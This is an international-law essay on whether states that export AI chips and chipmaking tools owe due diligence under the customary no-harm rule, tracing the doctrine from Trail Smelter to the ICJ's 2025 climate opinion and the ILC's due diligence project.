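# The no-harm rule and the duties of states that export AI chips and chipmaking tools

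## The chip supply chain and the legal question

Customary international law obliges every state to take care that activities on its territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, do not cause significant harm in other states. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule. They derive from it a duty to prevent, which requires a state to act before harm occurs if there is a risk of significant harm across a border. Courts and governments have developed the rule mostly in disputes over pollution and shared rivers. No court has applied it to the sale of computer hardware.

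A few firms in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and the United States supply most of the chips used for the largest AI models and the machines that make those chips. Their governments have the legal power to block many of the sales. If somebody used one of those models to do serious damage in another country, the injured state might well ask whether those governments should have taken more care. Knowing who sells what to whom helps show what the injured state could reasonably expect of them.

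### From the lithography machine to the model

An AI chip is a processor, together with its memory, built for training and running large AI models. It begins as a blank disc of silicon called a wafer. In the fabrication plant, deposition tools add a thin layer of material to the wafer, a lithography machine draws the circuit pattern in that layer, and etching and cleaning tools carve out the pattern and clear away the residue (Lin, *Beyond TSMC and EUV*). The plant then repeats these steps for the next layer.

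Lithography uses light, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Mass production of the most advanced processors needs extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch firm ASML builds machines that use it. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first among all equipment makers that year, with revenue of $27.5 billion. Dutch suppliers held 79% of the 2024 market for lithography tools of all generations combined, and Japanese suppliers held 17%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ASML's monopoly doesn't extend to the older deep ultraviolet machines, which the Japanese firm Nikon also sells. Lin points to widespread reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made fairly advanced phone chips with deep ultraviolet machines.

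A coater-developer coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, before the wafer goes into ASML's machine, and develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm, supplies every coater-developer that chipmakers use with EUV, according to a report in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun* cited by TrendForce (2025). The investor research service Envalith puts the firm's share of the whole coater-developer market at 91% in 2025.

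Tokyo Electron also makes etching equipment, but it has strong competitors in that market. In 2024, according to CSET, American firms made 59% of sales in dry etching, the kind that the finest circuits require. Japanese firms made 29% and Chinese firms 11%, and the Chinese share had risen by nine percentage points in five years. Deposition looks similar, with American suppliers at 61% and Japanese suppliers at 15%. A chipmaker that cannot buy a Japanese etcher can try an American or Chinese one, but ASML is the only source of EUV machines.

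The machines go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, which had 75% of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. TrendForce's separate count for the second quarter, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), is within a percentage point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter. Both counts include phone chips and much else, so they are only a rough guide to TSMC's share of AI chips. In TSMC's accounts, high-performance computing, a category somewhat wider than AI, made up 68% of third-quarter revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

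Nvidia, an American company and one of TSMC's largest customers, designs most of the world's AI chips and has other companies manufacture them. According to Gizmodo, its competitors together have about 10% of the market for AI graphics processors.

The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, often in a country that had no part in making them. The operator may then rent the computing power over the internet to customers somewhere else again. Megaspeed International is a real example, which NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes: the company has its base in Singapore and runs facilities in Malaysia. (American authorities have been investigating it over possible export control violations since 2024; the company says its business is lawful.)

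To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text or other data through it on thousands of these chips at once, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to improve its outputs. The trained model is a set of files. Anyone who has the files can copy them to another country and run the model there on far fewer chips than the training took. The hardware that produced a dangerous model may therefore be far from the computer someone uses to launch an attack.

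### Who can license the sales

Several governments along this chain can require a licence before goods leave. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by a Washington think tank, traces the legal basis for each. The Dutch government has the power to control exports of ASML's machines, since the European Union cannot itself order controls on chip technology. EU law lets a member state cite public security or human rights to control goods that are on no common list, and the Netherlands used that provision in 2023 to require licences for additional chipmaking tools. Japan imposed controls on 23 types of equipment the same year, under a 1949 foreign trade statute. Taiwan applies the control lists that groups of exporting countries have agreed among themselves. It can also restrict sales to particular users, though its powers are narrower than American ones.

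Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for China, and it claims authority over many chips and tools that foreign firms make with American technology. In November 2026 it announced a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. A country that hosts a data centre usually has no export to license, but it can regulate the operator like any other business in its territory.

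All of these are powers under domestic law. A government may use them to protect its own security, to please an ally or to favour an industry, or not use them at all. It is a separate question whether international law ever obliges a government to use them for the sake of people in another country.

### Custom, treaties and the bodies that interpret them

International law consists mainly of treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it. A customary rule is unwritten, and exists where states generally behave in a certain way because they accept that the law requires it, not just out of habit or courtesy. It binds even states that never signed anything, with a narrow and debated exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

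A state harmed by an AI model would probably have to rely on customary international law to hold an exporting state to account, because the written instruments offer it little. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral scheme for goods with both civilian and military uses, is a political commitment, not a treaty. Its members agree on lists of sensitive items, and each applies the lists through its own law. CSIS notes that adding an item requires every member's consent and can take up to three years.

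Unwritten rules of international law have to be pieced together from evidence, and two institutions do much of this. One is the International Law Commission (ILC), a body of 34 jurists, elected by the UN General Assembly, that drafts texts codifying international law and sometimes developing it. Its drafts are not binding by themselves, and their weight depends on how far states and courts accept them. In 2001 the ILC completed two texts that are easy to confuse. Its articles on state responsibility cover when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats them as the authoritative codification, and most lawyers would agree. The Prevention Articles cover hazardous activities that may cause harm across a border. Their core, the duty to prevent, is widely accepted as customary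 law, but lawyers disagree about how many of the detailed procedures built around it are also custom.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction, either for that case or in advance through a treaty or a general declaration. Many states have given no general consent, so an injured state with a good argument may still have no court to hear it. A judgment binds only the parties to the case.

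The ICJ also gives advisory opinions, in which the judges answer a legal question from the General Assembly or another authorized UN body. These proceedings have no claimant or defendant, and the opinions do not bind states. Governments and other courts still treat them as strong evidence of what the law is, and an opinion on customary international law can strengthen the legal position of states that could never have brought the matter to court.

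### Private sales and government omissions

When ASML sells a machine, the sale is not an act of the Netherlands under the settled rules on attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as the state's own. Ministries, courts, police and armed forces act for the state. So does a private person who exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An ordinary company does not, and neither dependence on government permits nor a public shareholding alone changes that.

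The official who grants an export licence, by contrast, acts for the state. So does a government that decides not to require a licence, or never makes a decision. The ILC's articles on state responsibility treat an omission as conduct, just like an act, if the state had an obligation to act.

The ICJ's judgment of 1980 in the Tehran hostages case shows how this works. Militants had stormed the American embassy in November 1979. The Court did not regard the initial attack as Iran's act, because it found no proof that the militants were then acting on the state's behalf. It held Iran responsible all the same. The authorities had a duty to protect the embassy, they knew that it needed help and they had the means to provide it, yet they did nothing. Their own inaction was the breach. (Only later, once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to maintain it, did the Court treat the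 occupation itself as an act of the state.)

A victim of AI misuse could similarly try to argue that a government is responsible for its own failure to control a toolmaker's private sale. This argument is weaker than the one against Iran, which had treaty obligations to protect the embassy and faced an immediate danger there. A government that licenses chipmaking tools has made no comparable commitment, so its obligation would have to come from the duty to prevent. Whether that duty covers exports is an open question.

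Even if it does, harm abroad would not by itself prove a breach. The duty to prevent is an obligation of conduct, so the state must make proper efforts but does not guarantee that they will succeed. Lawyers judge those efforts against a standard of care called due diligence. A state that falls short of it must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation and, as Boutin notes, may also have to give assurances that it will not happen again.

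Boutin also argues that a state can incur responsibility during an AI system's development or procurement, well before anyone deploys it. Her main subject is military AI, which the state itself develops, buys or uses. Her argument gives some support to the idea that responsibility can arise early in a technology's life, but it does not settle whether a government is responsible when its private firms sell general-purpose machines to foreign customers.

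### A scenario with four states

In a hypothetical case, a private firm in state N makes lithography machines and other chipmaking tools and exports them to a private manufacturer in state T. The manufacturer uses them to produce AI chips and sells 100,000 to a firm in state B. That firm installs them in a data centre in B, where a developer trains a model. Somebody then uses the model to disable hospitals in state V.

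N and T resemble the Netherlands and Taiwan, but nobody disputes T's statehood in this scenario, so the argument over Taiwan's status does not arise. The manufacturer also designs its own chips. A separate designer such as Nvidia would add a fifth government to consider.

The order is large but not extraordinary. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. The sale to B is about a ninth of that number.

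The answer may depend on facts that the scenario leaves open. These include what the governments of N and T knew about the firm in B, whether they required licences and what they checked before granting any. The attacker is also unidentified, and may have worked for the firm in B, rented time on its machines or obtained a copy of the model.

V's most direct complaint is against the attacker, and after that perhaps against B, where the training took place. T is one sale removed from B, and N is two. Neither government took part in the attack, and the companies that made the sales were private. But each government had the power to stop a sale that was necessary for the training in B, at least on those chips. No court has ruled on such a case, so what the law requires of N and T remains an open question.

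## The no-harm rule from Trail Smelter to the 2025 climate opinion

If V brought a claim against N or T, its lawyers would have to argue from cases about smoke, river water and greenhouse gases. The idea behind the no-harm rule is older than those cases. Its best-known early statement comes from a 1928 arbitration between the Netherlands and the United States over sovereignty of Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. The sole arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, ruled for the Netherlands, which had actually exercised authority on the island.

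Huber reasoned in part that sovereignty brings a duty as well as a right. A state may exclude every other government from its territory, but in return it must protect the rights of other states there, including the rights they may claim for their nationals. A government that is never present cannot do this, which is one reason Huber gave little weight to the American claim, which rested on an old Spanish discovery.

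Huber was writing about the rights of foreigners and their governments inside a state's own borders, and V's hospitals are far outside N's borders. The duty could help V only after later courts extended it to harm that starts in one state and causes damage in another.

An even earlier arbitration involved something closer to an export. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, which then raided Union merchant ships for the Confederacy. In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain and the United States agreed to let arbitrators judge whether Britain had used due diligence to stop such ships from leaving. The arbitrators decided in 1872 that it had not, and Britain paid $15.5 million. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings 2025), a talk to European government lawyers, places the case near the start of the concept's history. But the arbitrators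 were applying rules about wartime neutrality that the two governments had written into the treaty for this dispute, and V has no such treaty with N.

### The Trail smelter

A private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, owned the smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border. The smelter processed lead and zinc ore and emitted large amounts of sulphur dioxide. Canadian farmers had already won compensation for ruined crops when the company built 409-foot stacks in the mid-1920s to disperse the smoke. The wind then carried more of the smoke down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. By 1930 the plant was emitting about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month.

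American farmers complained of scorched crops and dying trees. The company offered to pay them or buy their land, but Washington State law barred foreigners from owning it. The farmers turned to the US government, and their complaint became a dispute between the United States and Canada.

In 1931 a joint commission of the two countries recommended $350,000 for all damage up to the start of 1932. The farmers had hoped for far more, and the American government rejected the settlement under political pressure. Under a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and a three-member tribunal would deal with any later damage. In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000. The American side had argued that the fumes also did "invisible injury", stunting plants that showed no burns. The arbitrators found its evidence unconvincing and compensated only for damage that it could demonstrate.

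In the best-known passage of its final decision, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory or to people and property there. The case must be "of serious consequence", and "clear and convincing evidence" must establish the injury. Many summaries leave out these conditions. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the holding simply as a ban on causing significant injury to another state or people in its territory. V would have to meet a threshold of seriousness under either version. The standard of proof could be harder to meet, since V would be trying to trace an attack back through a model and a data centre to particular machines.

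The tribunal also set operating rules for the smelter, based on experts' studies of how the smoke moved during several growing seasons. The plant had to measure wind, turbulence and sulphur dioxide, and the amount of sulphur it could emit per hour varied with the weather, the time of day and the season. It had to cut emissions sharply when the air was still during the growing season. Either government could later ask for changes to the limits, and scientists would settle any disagreement. If the smoke still caused damage, Canada had to pay for it, even if the smelter had followed every rule.

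That last obligation goes further than the modern duty to prevent, under which a state that has taken proper care is not responsible for the harm that follows. It came from the terms the two governments had agreed. Canada had agreed to arbitrate about compensation, and nobody asked the tribunal to decide whether Canadian officials had been careless. The convention also let the tribunal draw on American law. The tribunal found no earlier international decision on air pollution, and relied heavily on the United States Supreme Court's rulings in disputes between American states. Some scholars therefore doubt that the award is much of a precedent.

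The award does help V on the conduct of private firms, though. The arbitrators held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct and said that the Canadian government had a duty to make sure the plant complied. They did not explain why Canada was responsible for a private company's smoke. Most lawyers today would base that responsibility on Canada's own duty to regulate the company, and V would have to frame its complaint about N's licensing in the same way.

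N would reply that the smelter was in Canada throughout, so Canada could order it to cut its emissions at any time. N cannot directly control a lithography machine once it has gone to T.

### From Stockholm to the River Uruguay

The Trail holding was about fumes, but the ICJ put the idea in general terms in *Corfu Channel* (1949), when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in Albanian waters. In 1972 governments at a UN environment conference in Stockholm declared, in Principle 21, that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The responsibility extends to areas outside any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

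Principle 21 was broader than the Trail Smelter holding. It covered all kinds of environmental damage, and it replaced territory with "jurisdiction or control", which can cover a ship or a satellite. But the Stockholm declaration was not a treaty, and governments' approval of a conference text does not by itself make it customary law.

The ICJ supplied the missing authority in 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments argued that environmental law forbade their use. The judges did not accept that environmental treaties took away a state's right to defend itself, but they did confirm the general rule. States must ensure that activities within their "jurisdiction and control" respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control, and this obligation, they wrote, is "now part of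 the corpus of international law relating to the environment". (The Stockholm text has "or" where the Court wrote "and". The Court gave no reason for the change.)

Neither text shows what a government has to do about a private company. The ICJ's 2010 decision in *Pulp Mills* is more helpful. The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2003 Uruguay authorised a Spanish company to build a pulp mill on the river bank, and in 2005 it authorised a Finnish company, Botnia, to build another. The Spanish company gave up its site, but Botnia's mill began production in 2007. Argentina feared pollution and took Uruguay to court under a 1975 treaty in which the two countries had agreed to consult each other about such projects and to protect the river.

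The treaty governed the case, but the Court used customary law to interpret the treaty. The judges wrote that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to another state's environment. They traced this duty to the care that a state owes in its own territory, and cited *Corfu Channel*. To meet the duty, a government must pass suitable laws, enforce them with a certain level of vigilance, and supervise private operators as well as public ones.

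Uruguay lost on procedure because it had authorised the mills before giving the joint river commission and Argentina the information that the treaty required. It won on substance, as the Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to act with the necessary care or that harm to the river had resulted (McDonald, 2019). The judges declined to order the removal of Botnia's mill and treated their finding of a procedural breach as sufficient redress.

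The split result shows that a government can break the law without causing any proven damage, by failing to tell its neighbour in time. V could not easily repeat Argentina's success, because Uruguay's detailed duties to inform and consult came from the 1975 treaty. V would also have the same difficulty as Argentina in proving the substantive claim, because a court would want evidence of what N's officials had failed to do, and most of it would be in N's files.

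### The climate opinion of 2025

By 2010 the ICJ had accepted that the duty covered damage one state does to another's environment. It was less clear whether the duty also covered harm that had countless sources and spread across the world. In March 2023, after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu, the General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

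The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) first records that the participating states and organisations generally agreed that a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment exists. That agreement is itself evidence of custom, because governments were stating their legal positions to a court. For environmental harm, the existence of the duty is now about as settled as anything in customary international law.

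Some governments argued that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, as in the Court's earlier cases, and that climate change is too cumulative and global to count. The Court rejected this argument. It cited its 1996 statement of the duty, which included areas beyond national control, and concluded that the duty had never been confined to direct harm from one state to another and therefore applies to the climate.

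N and T would probably make a similar argument about directness, because several sales and several independent decisions lie between their licensing offices and V's hospitals. The 2025 opinion makes it harder for them to win on that ground alone. But the Court was dealing with a risk it called indisputably established, based on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and with gases that do harm wherever anyone releases them. Chips do damage only when somebody decides to misuse them. The opinion therefore weakens the objection that the chain is too indirect, but it does not show that the no-harm rule covers a chain of this kind.

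The Court also described the duty in general terms, as an obligation of conduct that requires a state to "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent harm so far as possible. It took this formula from its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia. The word "reasonably" is important because the *Pulp Mills* wording lacks it and, taken literally, could require a government to shut down an industry. What is reasonable depends on the facts of each case, including what science and technology can reveal about the risk and what the state can do. For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent".

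Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, sees the Court's insistence that states must regulate private actors as a "golden thread" running through its treatment of customary international law, the Paris Agreement and human rights. The Court also said that licensing fossil fuel production could breach a state's obligations. A chip-exporting state could not defend itself merely by pointing out that a private company had made the sale.

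Some participants argued that the climate treaties had replaced customary law under the principle of *lex specialis*, by which a specific rule can displace a general one. They said the treaties were careful compromises that an unwritten duty should not upset. The Court applied a test from the ILC's work on state responsibility, under which the specific rule prevails only if the two rules actually conflict or the states that made the specific rule meant it to exclude the general one. The judges found no conflict and no such intention, so the customary duty applies alongside the treaties. Foster points out that the duty will therefore continue to bind the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect.

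An exporting state might try the same defence with the Wassenaar Arrangement, saying that it controls everything on the agreed lists and owes nothing more. The defence looks even weaker here than it did in the climate case, because Wassenaar is only a political commitment. But the Court did accept that a state's compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it is substantially meeting its customary duties too. By analogy, N could offer its faithful use of the Wassenaar lists as evidence of care. The weight of that evidence would depend on whether the lists address the danger in question, and Wassenaar's members drew them up mainly with military uses in mind.

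### The no-harm rule, the duty to prevent and due diligence

Courts and governments often use these three terms interchangeably. Ridings observes that states' submissions in the climate case used them in inconsistent and overlapping ways. The judges have not always been careful either. In *Pulp Mills* the Court derived the duty to prevent from due diligence, then used due diligence to judge whether Uruguay had complied with its duties.

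The Trail smelter case illustrates the difference between the no-harm rule, the duty to prevent, and due diligence. Under the no-harm rule, Canada could not let anyone use its territory to cause serious damage in Washington State. The duty to prevent required Canada to act once it could foresee a risk of such damage, without waiting until more crops were damaged. Due diligence is the standard for judging Canada's efforts. A court applying it would look at what Canadian officials knew, whether they had set limits on the smelter, and whether anyone was checking the instruments.

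In V's case, these are separate points of dispute. V must show that the no-harm rule covers this kind of damage and that the risk was great enough to require N to act before the sale. Whether N's licensing officials did their work properly matters only if V shows both, because even careless licensing breaches no international obligation if N had no duty to control the export.

In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), Oyarzábal, a member of the ILC, similarly suggests treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and prevention as its more detailed form in environmental law, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess environmental impact. Due diligence would then be the standard for judging whether a state has complied with the prevention principle.

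Oyarzábal's arrangement could make V's case harder. If the duty to prevent belongs to environmental law, a state complaining about disabled hospitals may have to rely on the no-harm rule itself, about which courts have said much less. V would answer that the Prevention Articles define harm to include harm to people and property. Oyarzábal presents his arrangement only as one workable option, and the ILC has not adopted it.

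### Whether due diligence is a duty of its own

Some lawyers believe that international law contains a general duty of due diligence that applies to states whatever the subject. If they are right, V would not have to fit its claim into environmental law. McDonald, a British Foreign Office lawyer when he wrote his article, argues that no such duty exists. In his view, due diligence is always part of some other rule, and a lawyer has to find that rule before asking how much care it requires.

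McDonald's evidence is the ICJ's own case law. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's duty to warn ships followed from established principles, including the freedom of maritime communication. The Democratic Republic of the Congo cited provisions from seven treaty regimes to support its claim that Uganda had failed in its "obligation of vigilance" as an occupying power. In the Bosnian genocide case, the Court noted that many treaties contain duties of prevention whose content varies, and it expressly declined to lay down a general approach for all of them. McDonald takes this as a warning against carrying a standard of care from one field of law into another, as V would do by applying the law of river pollution to computer chips.

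He also worries that governments might make fewer checks before they act if lawyers treated every check as proof of a legal duty. Governments make many such checks, partly because the law requires it and partly because it is sensible policy, and they rarely say which. If N screens the buyers of its lithography machines carefully but purely as a matter of policy, its practice is poor evidence that customary international law requires export screening for V's benefit.

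But McDonald's reading of *Corfu Channel* is open to challenge. The Court based Albania's duty partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. McDonald regards this as an ordinary rule that happens to require some care. Ridings appears to see it as the point at which due diligence became a duty of its own, and she notes that many governments rely on the same formula when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace. Part of the disagreement is therefore about labels, since both accept that the Court held Albania to an obligation of this kind.

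The remaining difference is scope. The *Corfu Channel* formula protects other states' rights, and Ridings asks which rights those are. McDonald quotes the legal scholar Sarah Heathcote, who distinguishes rights from mere interests. Her example is a government that fails to prevent a banking collapse and so sets off a global financial crisis. Other countries suffer enormously, but in her view they have no established right that the government could have violated, so it has not breached a duty of due diligence. V would want to identify a right that the attack on its hospitals had infringed, rather than rely on the scale of the suffering.

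Ridings thinks due diligence has existed both as a duty in itself and as a standard attached to other duties. Courts and governments first treated it as a duty, and by the early 2000s scholars had come to prefer the idea of a standard. Some people dismissed it as soft law because the standard was so flexible. She thinks the climate opinions of 2024 and 2025, from the ICJ and two other international courts, have made that dismissal untenable. Subedi (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, likewise believes the ICJ has turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard.

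A stronger due diligence standard may still apply only as part of another obligation. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asks whether the ICJ has made room for a general customary obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to other obligations. The parts of the opinion on custom favour the narrower reading. The judges discussed due diligence as the conduct that the duty to prevent environmental harm requires, and did not need to decide whether it exists apart from that duty. V could cite the opinion to support a general duty but could not claim that the Court had recognised one.

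Lawyers also disagree about whether due diligence is a primary rule, which sets out what states must do, or a secondary rule, which determines when a state is responsible for a breach and what follows. Most writers consider it primary. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, reopens the question, and notes that the ILC considered due diligence while preparing its articles on state responsibility but left it out of the final text. Ridings raises the related concern that a general duty of due diligence might indirectly reintroduce a requirement of fault, which the ILC deliberately dropped from those articles as a general condition.

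### The International Law Commission's project

The ILC is now trying to clarify this. In 2024 it added due diligence to its long-term programme of work, based on a syllabus by Ridings, a member of the Commission. The French text of the syllabus, *La diligence due en droit international*, describes the early case law as resting on the idea that states must prevent uses of their territory that injure other states' rights and interests. "Interests" is a broad word, and if the Commission eventually endorsed it, Heathcote's distinction would be much weaker.

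On 30 May 2025 the ILC moved the topic to its active programme and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts reports for the others to comment on. The General Assembly took note of the decision that December. Her first report, document A/CN.4/792 of 4 March 2026, is mainly a survey. According to the ILC's *Due diligence in international law*, an official guide to the project, the report reviews the material from the late nineteenth century onwards and the ILC's own earlier work, identifies the issues to examine, and discusses what form the final product might take. UNIDIR adds that the report acknowledges that the concept's legal character is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to all fields.

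The Commission debated the report in July 2026. Oyarzábal's statement of 6 July did not mention chip exports, but several of its points bear on them. He warned against simply extending environmental law to other fields. Environmental law has the most developed practice, he said, but some of its requirements may be too closely tied to the environment to transfer without distortion. He also said that several states had argued in the climate proceedings for a due diligence obligation that reaches beyond the environment and has no minimum threshold of harm. If the Commission accepted that argument, it would have to explain how the result fits with its own Prevention Articles.

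The older cases tie due diligence to what happens on a state's land or in its waters. Oyarzábal also wants the Commission to decide whether the duty is about territory and neighbours or about how states should behave internationally in general. He thinks the first report largely failed to address this question. The answer could be decisive for N, since the sale takes place under N's laws but the dangerous use of the chips happens somewhere else.

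He also asked for more work on private companies and global value chains. Human rights bodies increasingly hold that states must regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad, and he wants the Commission to decide whether this is a due diligence duty of the state itself or a matter for the rules on helping another state break the law. He noted that those rules already matter for arms transfers. They would help V less, at least if the attacker was a private person and no state had committed a wrong that N could have assisted.

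Oyarzábal and Ridings agree that it is too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary or a secondary rule. Neither the first report nor one member's statement changes the law. Governments could next respond in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, which opened its debate on the ILC's work on 26 October 2026. Ridings writes on her website, in *International Law Commission*, that states and international organisations have also been asked for examples of their practice, which she will use in her second report.

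## Which harms from AI the rule covers

Software caused V's hospitals to stop working, and none of the leading cases on the no-harm rule involved software. Before V can complain that a state licensed exports carelessly, it has to show that this kind of damage counts as harm in law. The fullest definition of harm is in the ILC's Prevention Articles.

### The physical-consequences test

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), which contains the articles and a commentary, defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. The harm must occur in a place under the jurisdiction or control of a state other than the state of origin, which is the state where the hazardous activity takes place or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. The two states need not share a border. The deaths of patients because a hospital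 cannot treat them are harm to persons, so V meets this part of the definition.

Article 1 is harder for V. It limits the articles to activities that risk causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". According to the commentary, the consequence must arise from the very nature of the activity, "in response to a natural law". The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality and not from an intervening policy decision. The Trail smelter passes this test because the wind carried its smoke to the crops without any further human decision.

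The Commission illustrates the limit with a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the danger that stored explosives will go off by accident, because that danger comes from the materials themselves. They do not cover harm from a later war, since storing weapons does not mean that anyone will fight with them.

Members of the International Law Commission wanted a manageable topic, so they agreed to leave out harm that states cause through monetary, socio-economic or similar policies. When a large country raises interest rates or subsidises its steelmakers, for example, people elsewhere may lose their jobs. If the articles covered such effects, a government might have to consult its neighbours about much of its economic policy. The Commission thought a physical test was the most effective way to exclude these cases.

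The test therefore limits only the articles. The Commission does not claim in its commentary that customary law has the same limits, and V's claim could fail the test and still rest on another customary rule, if V can find one. The Commission also did not confine the articles to the industries it knew in 2001. It rejected proposals to list hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date and partly because the danger usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. N could not argue that the articles exclude AI merely because they do not mention it.

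### How much harm is significant

The harm must also be "significant", which the International Law Commission explains as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. This is a lower threshold than the "serious consequence" in the Trail Smelter award. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like human health, industry, property or agriculture, and the effect must be measurable by objective standards. States have to tolerate lesser harm from one another.

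An attack that delayed a few appointments in V for an afternoon would be detectable in the hospitals' records but perhaps not significant. One that closed emergency departments for a week would be significant by any standard, and V could prove the harm with counts of diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and deaths. Cases between these two are harder to judge. The Commission accepts that the threshold involves a value judgment, which can change as knowledge grows and people come to care more about a particular resource. For example, losing access to computer records for a day might have seemed trivial in 2001, when many hospitals still kept paper files.

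### A broader reading based on other states' rights

If V's claim fails the physical-consequences test, its best alternative is to rely on the *Corfu Channel* formula on other states' rights, which does not require a physical link.

*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) applies the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm principle to AI, treating them as separate customary duties with different conditions. Under the *Corfu Channel* principle, the injured state must identify a right that someone's act infringed, and the territorial state must have known or had reason to know about the act, which can be a private person's. The no-harm principle requires significant harm but no infringement of a right, and even a lawful activity can trigger it.

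Coco and Dias also believe that the no-harm principle itself extends to some non-physical harm. They accept that the Prevention Articles deal only with physical uses of territory, but they cite Robert Quentin-Baxter, the ILC's special rapporteur on the subject, who wrote in 1983 that there had never been an intention to reduce the topic to ecological questions. The quotation supports their view less than it seems to, because Quentin-Baxter was refusing to narrow the topic to ecology or to any other subcategory of the physical uses of territory. His statement is a good answer to someone who says the rule is only about the environment, but it does not show that the rule covers harm with no physical element.

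Their other evidence comes from UN surveys of state practice, which mention revenue lost after a boundary was drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. These examples only weakly support a rule about entirely digital harm, since even the anxiety about nuclear damage begins with a physical hazard.

Coco and Dias also describe two duties that apply only in particular circumstances. Under humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, every state must do what it can to ensure that others respect the rules, and they apply this duty to states that sell AI technology that someone may use in a war. V could invoke it if the attack on its hospitals were part of an armed conflict. Human rights law requires a state to protect people within its jurisdiction from foreseeable abuses by private companies. Patients in V are normally outside the jurisdiction of B, T and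 N, although Coco and Dias argue that a state's obligations may extend abroad where it has functional control over people's enjoyment of their rights.

The measures they propose include impact assessments before deployment, continued testing, human oversight and domestic legislation. All of these are easier for a state where someone develops or runs the AI system than for a state that exported the machines used to make the system's chips.

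*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, takes a similar but more cautious position on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision by operating other software. It says that international law "arguably" requires care from a state that allows people to develop and deploy agents on its territory, and that this care extends to harm to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

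### Five kinds of harm

V's own case ends in physical harm, since patients miss treatment and some may die. But if the activity is training or hosting a model in B, V suffers no harm until somebody decides to attack, much as a stockpile of weapons harms nobody abroad until a government goes to war. V could reply that the commentary excludes harm that results from intervening *policy* decisions, and that a criminal's decision to attack a hospital is not a policy. This is a fair point about the wording, but a crime does not follow from a data centre by a law of nature either. The narrow reading, which confines the rule to the Prevention Articles as the ILC wrote them, therefore probably does not cover the attack. The broader reading probably does, because Huber's award in *Island of Palmas* described the rights that a state must protect as including other states' right to integrity and inviolability,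 and a foreign attack that disables hospitals probably violates that right.

An engineered pathogen fits the narrow reading much better. Suppose a laboratory in B uses a model to design a more contagious virus, and the virus escapes. The virus spreads by natural processes, just as smoke does, so the articles cover the laboratory's work. If somebody releases the virus on purpose, it still spreads naturally, but the narrow reading covers the harm less clearly because a human decision intervenes. The broader reading easily covers a deliberate release. The articles could apply even though international law already prohibits biological weapons, because the International Law Commission wanted an affected state to be able to demand prevention whether or not the activity was lawful. Under either reading, V's complaint is strongest against B. A model that only supplied the design has no dangerous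 physical property of its own.

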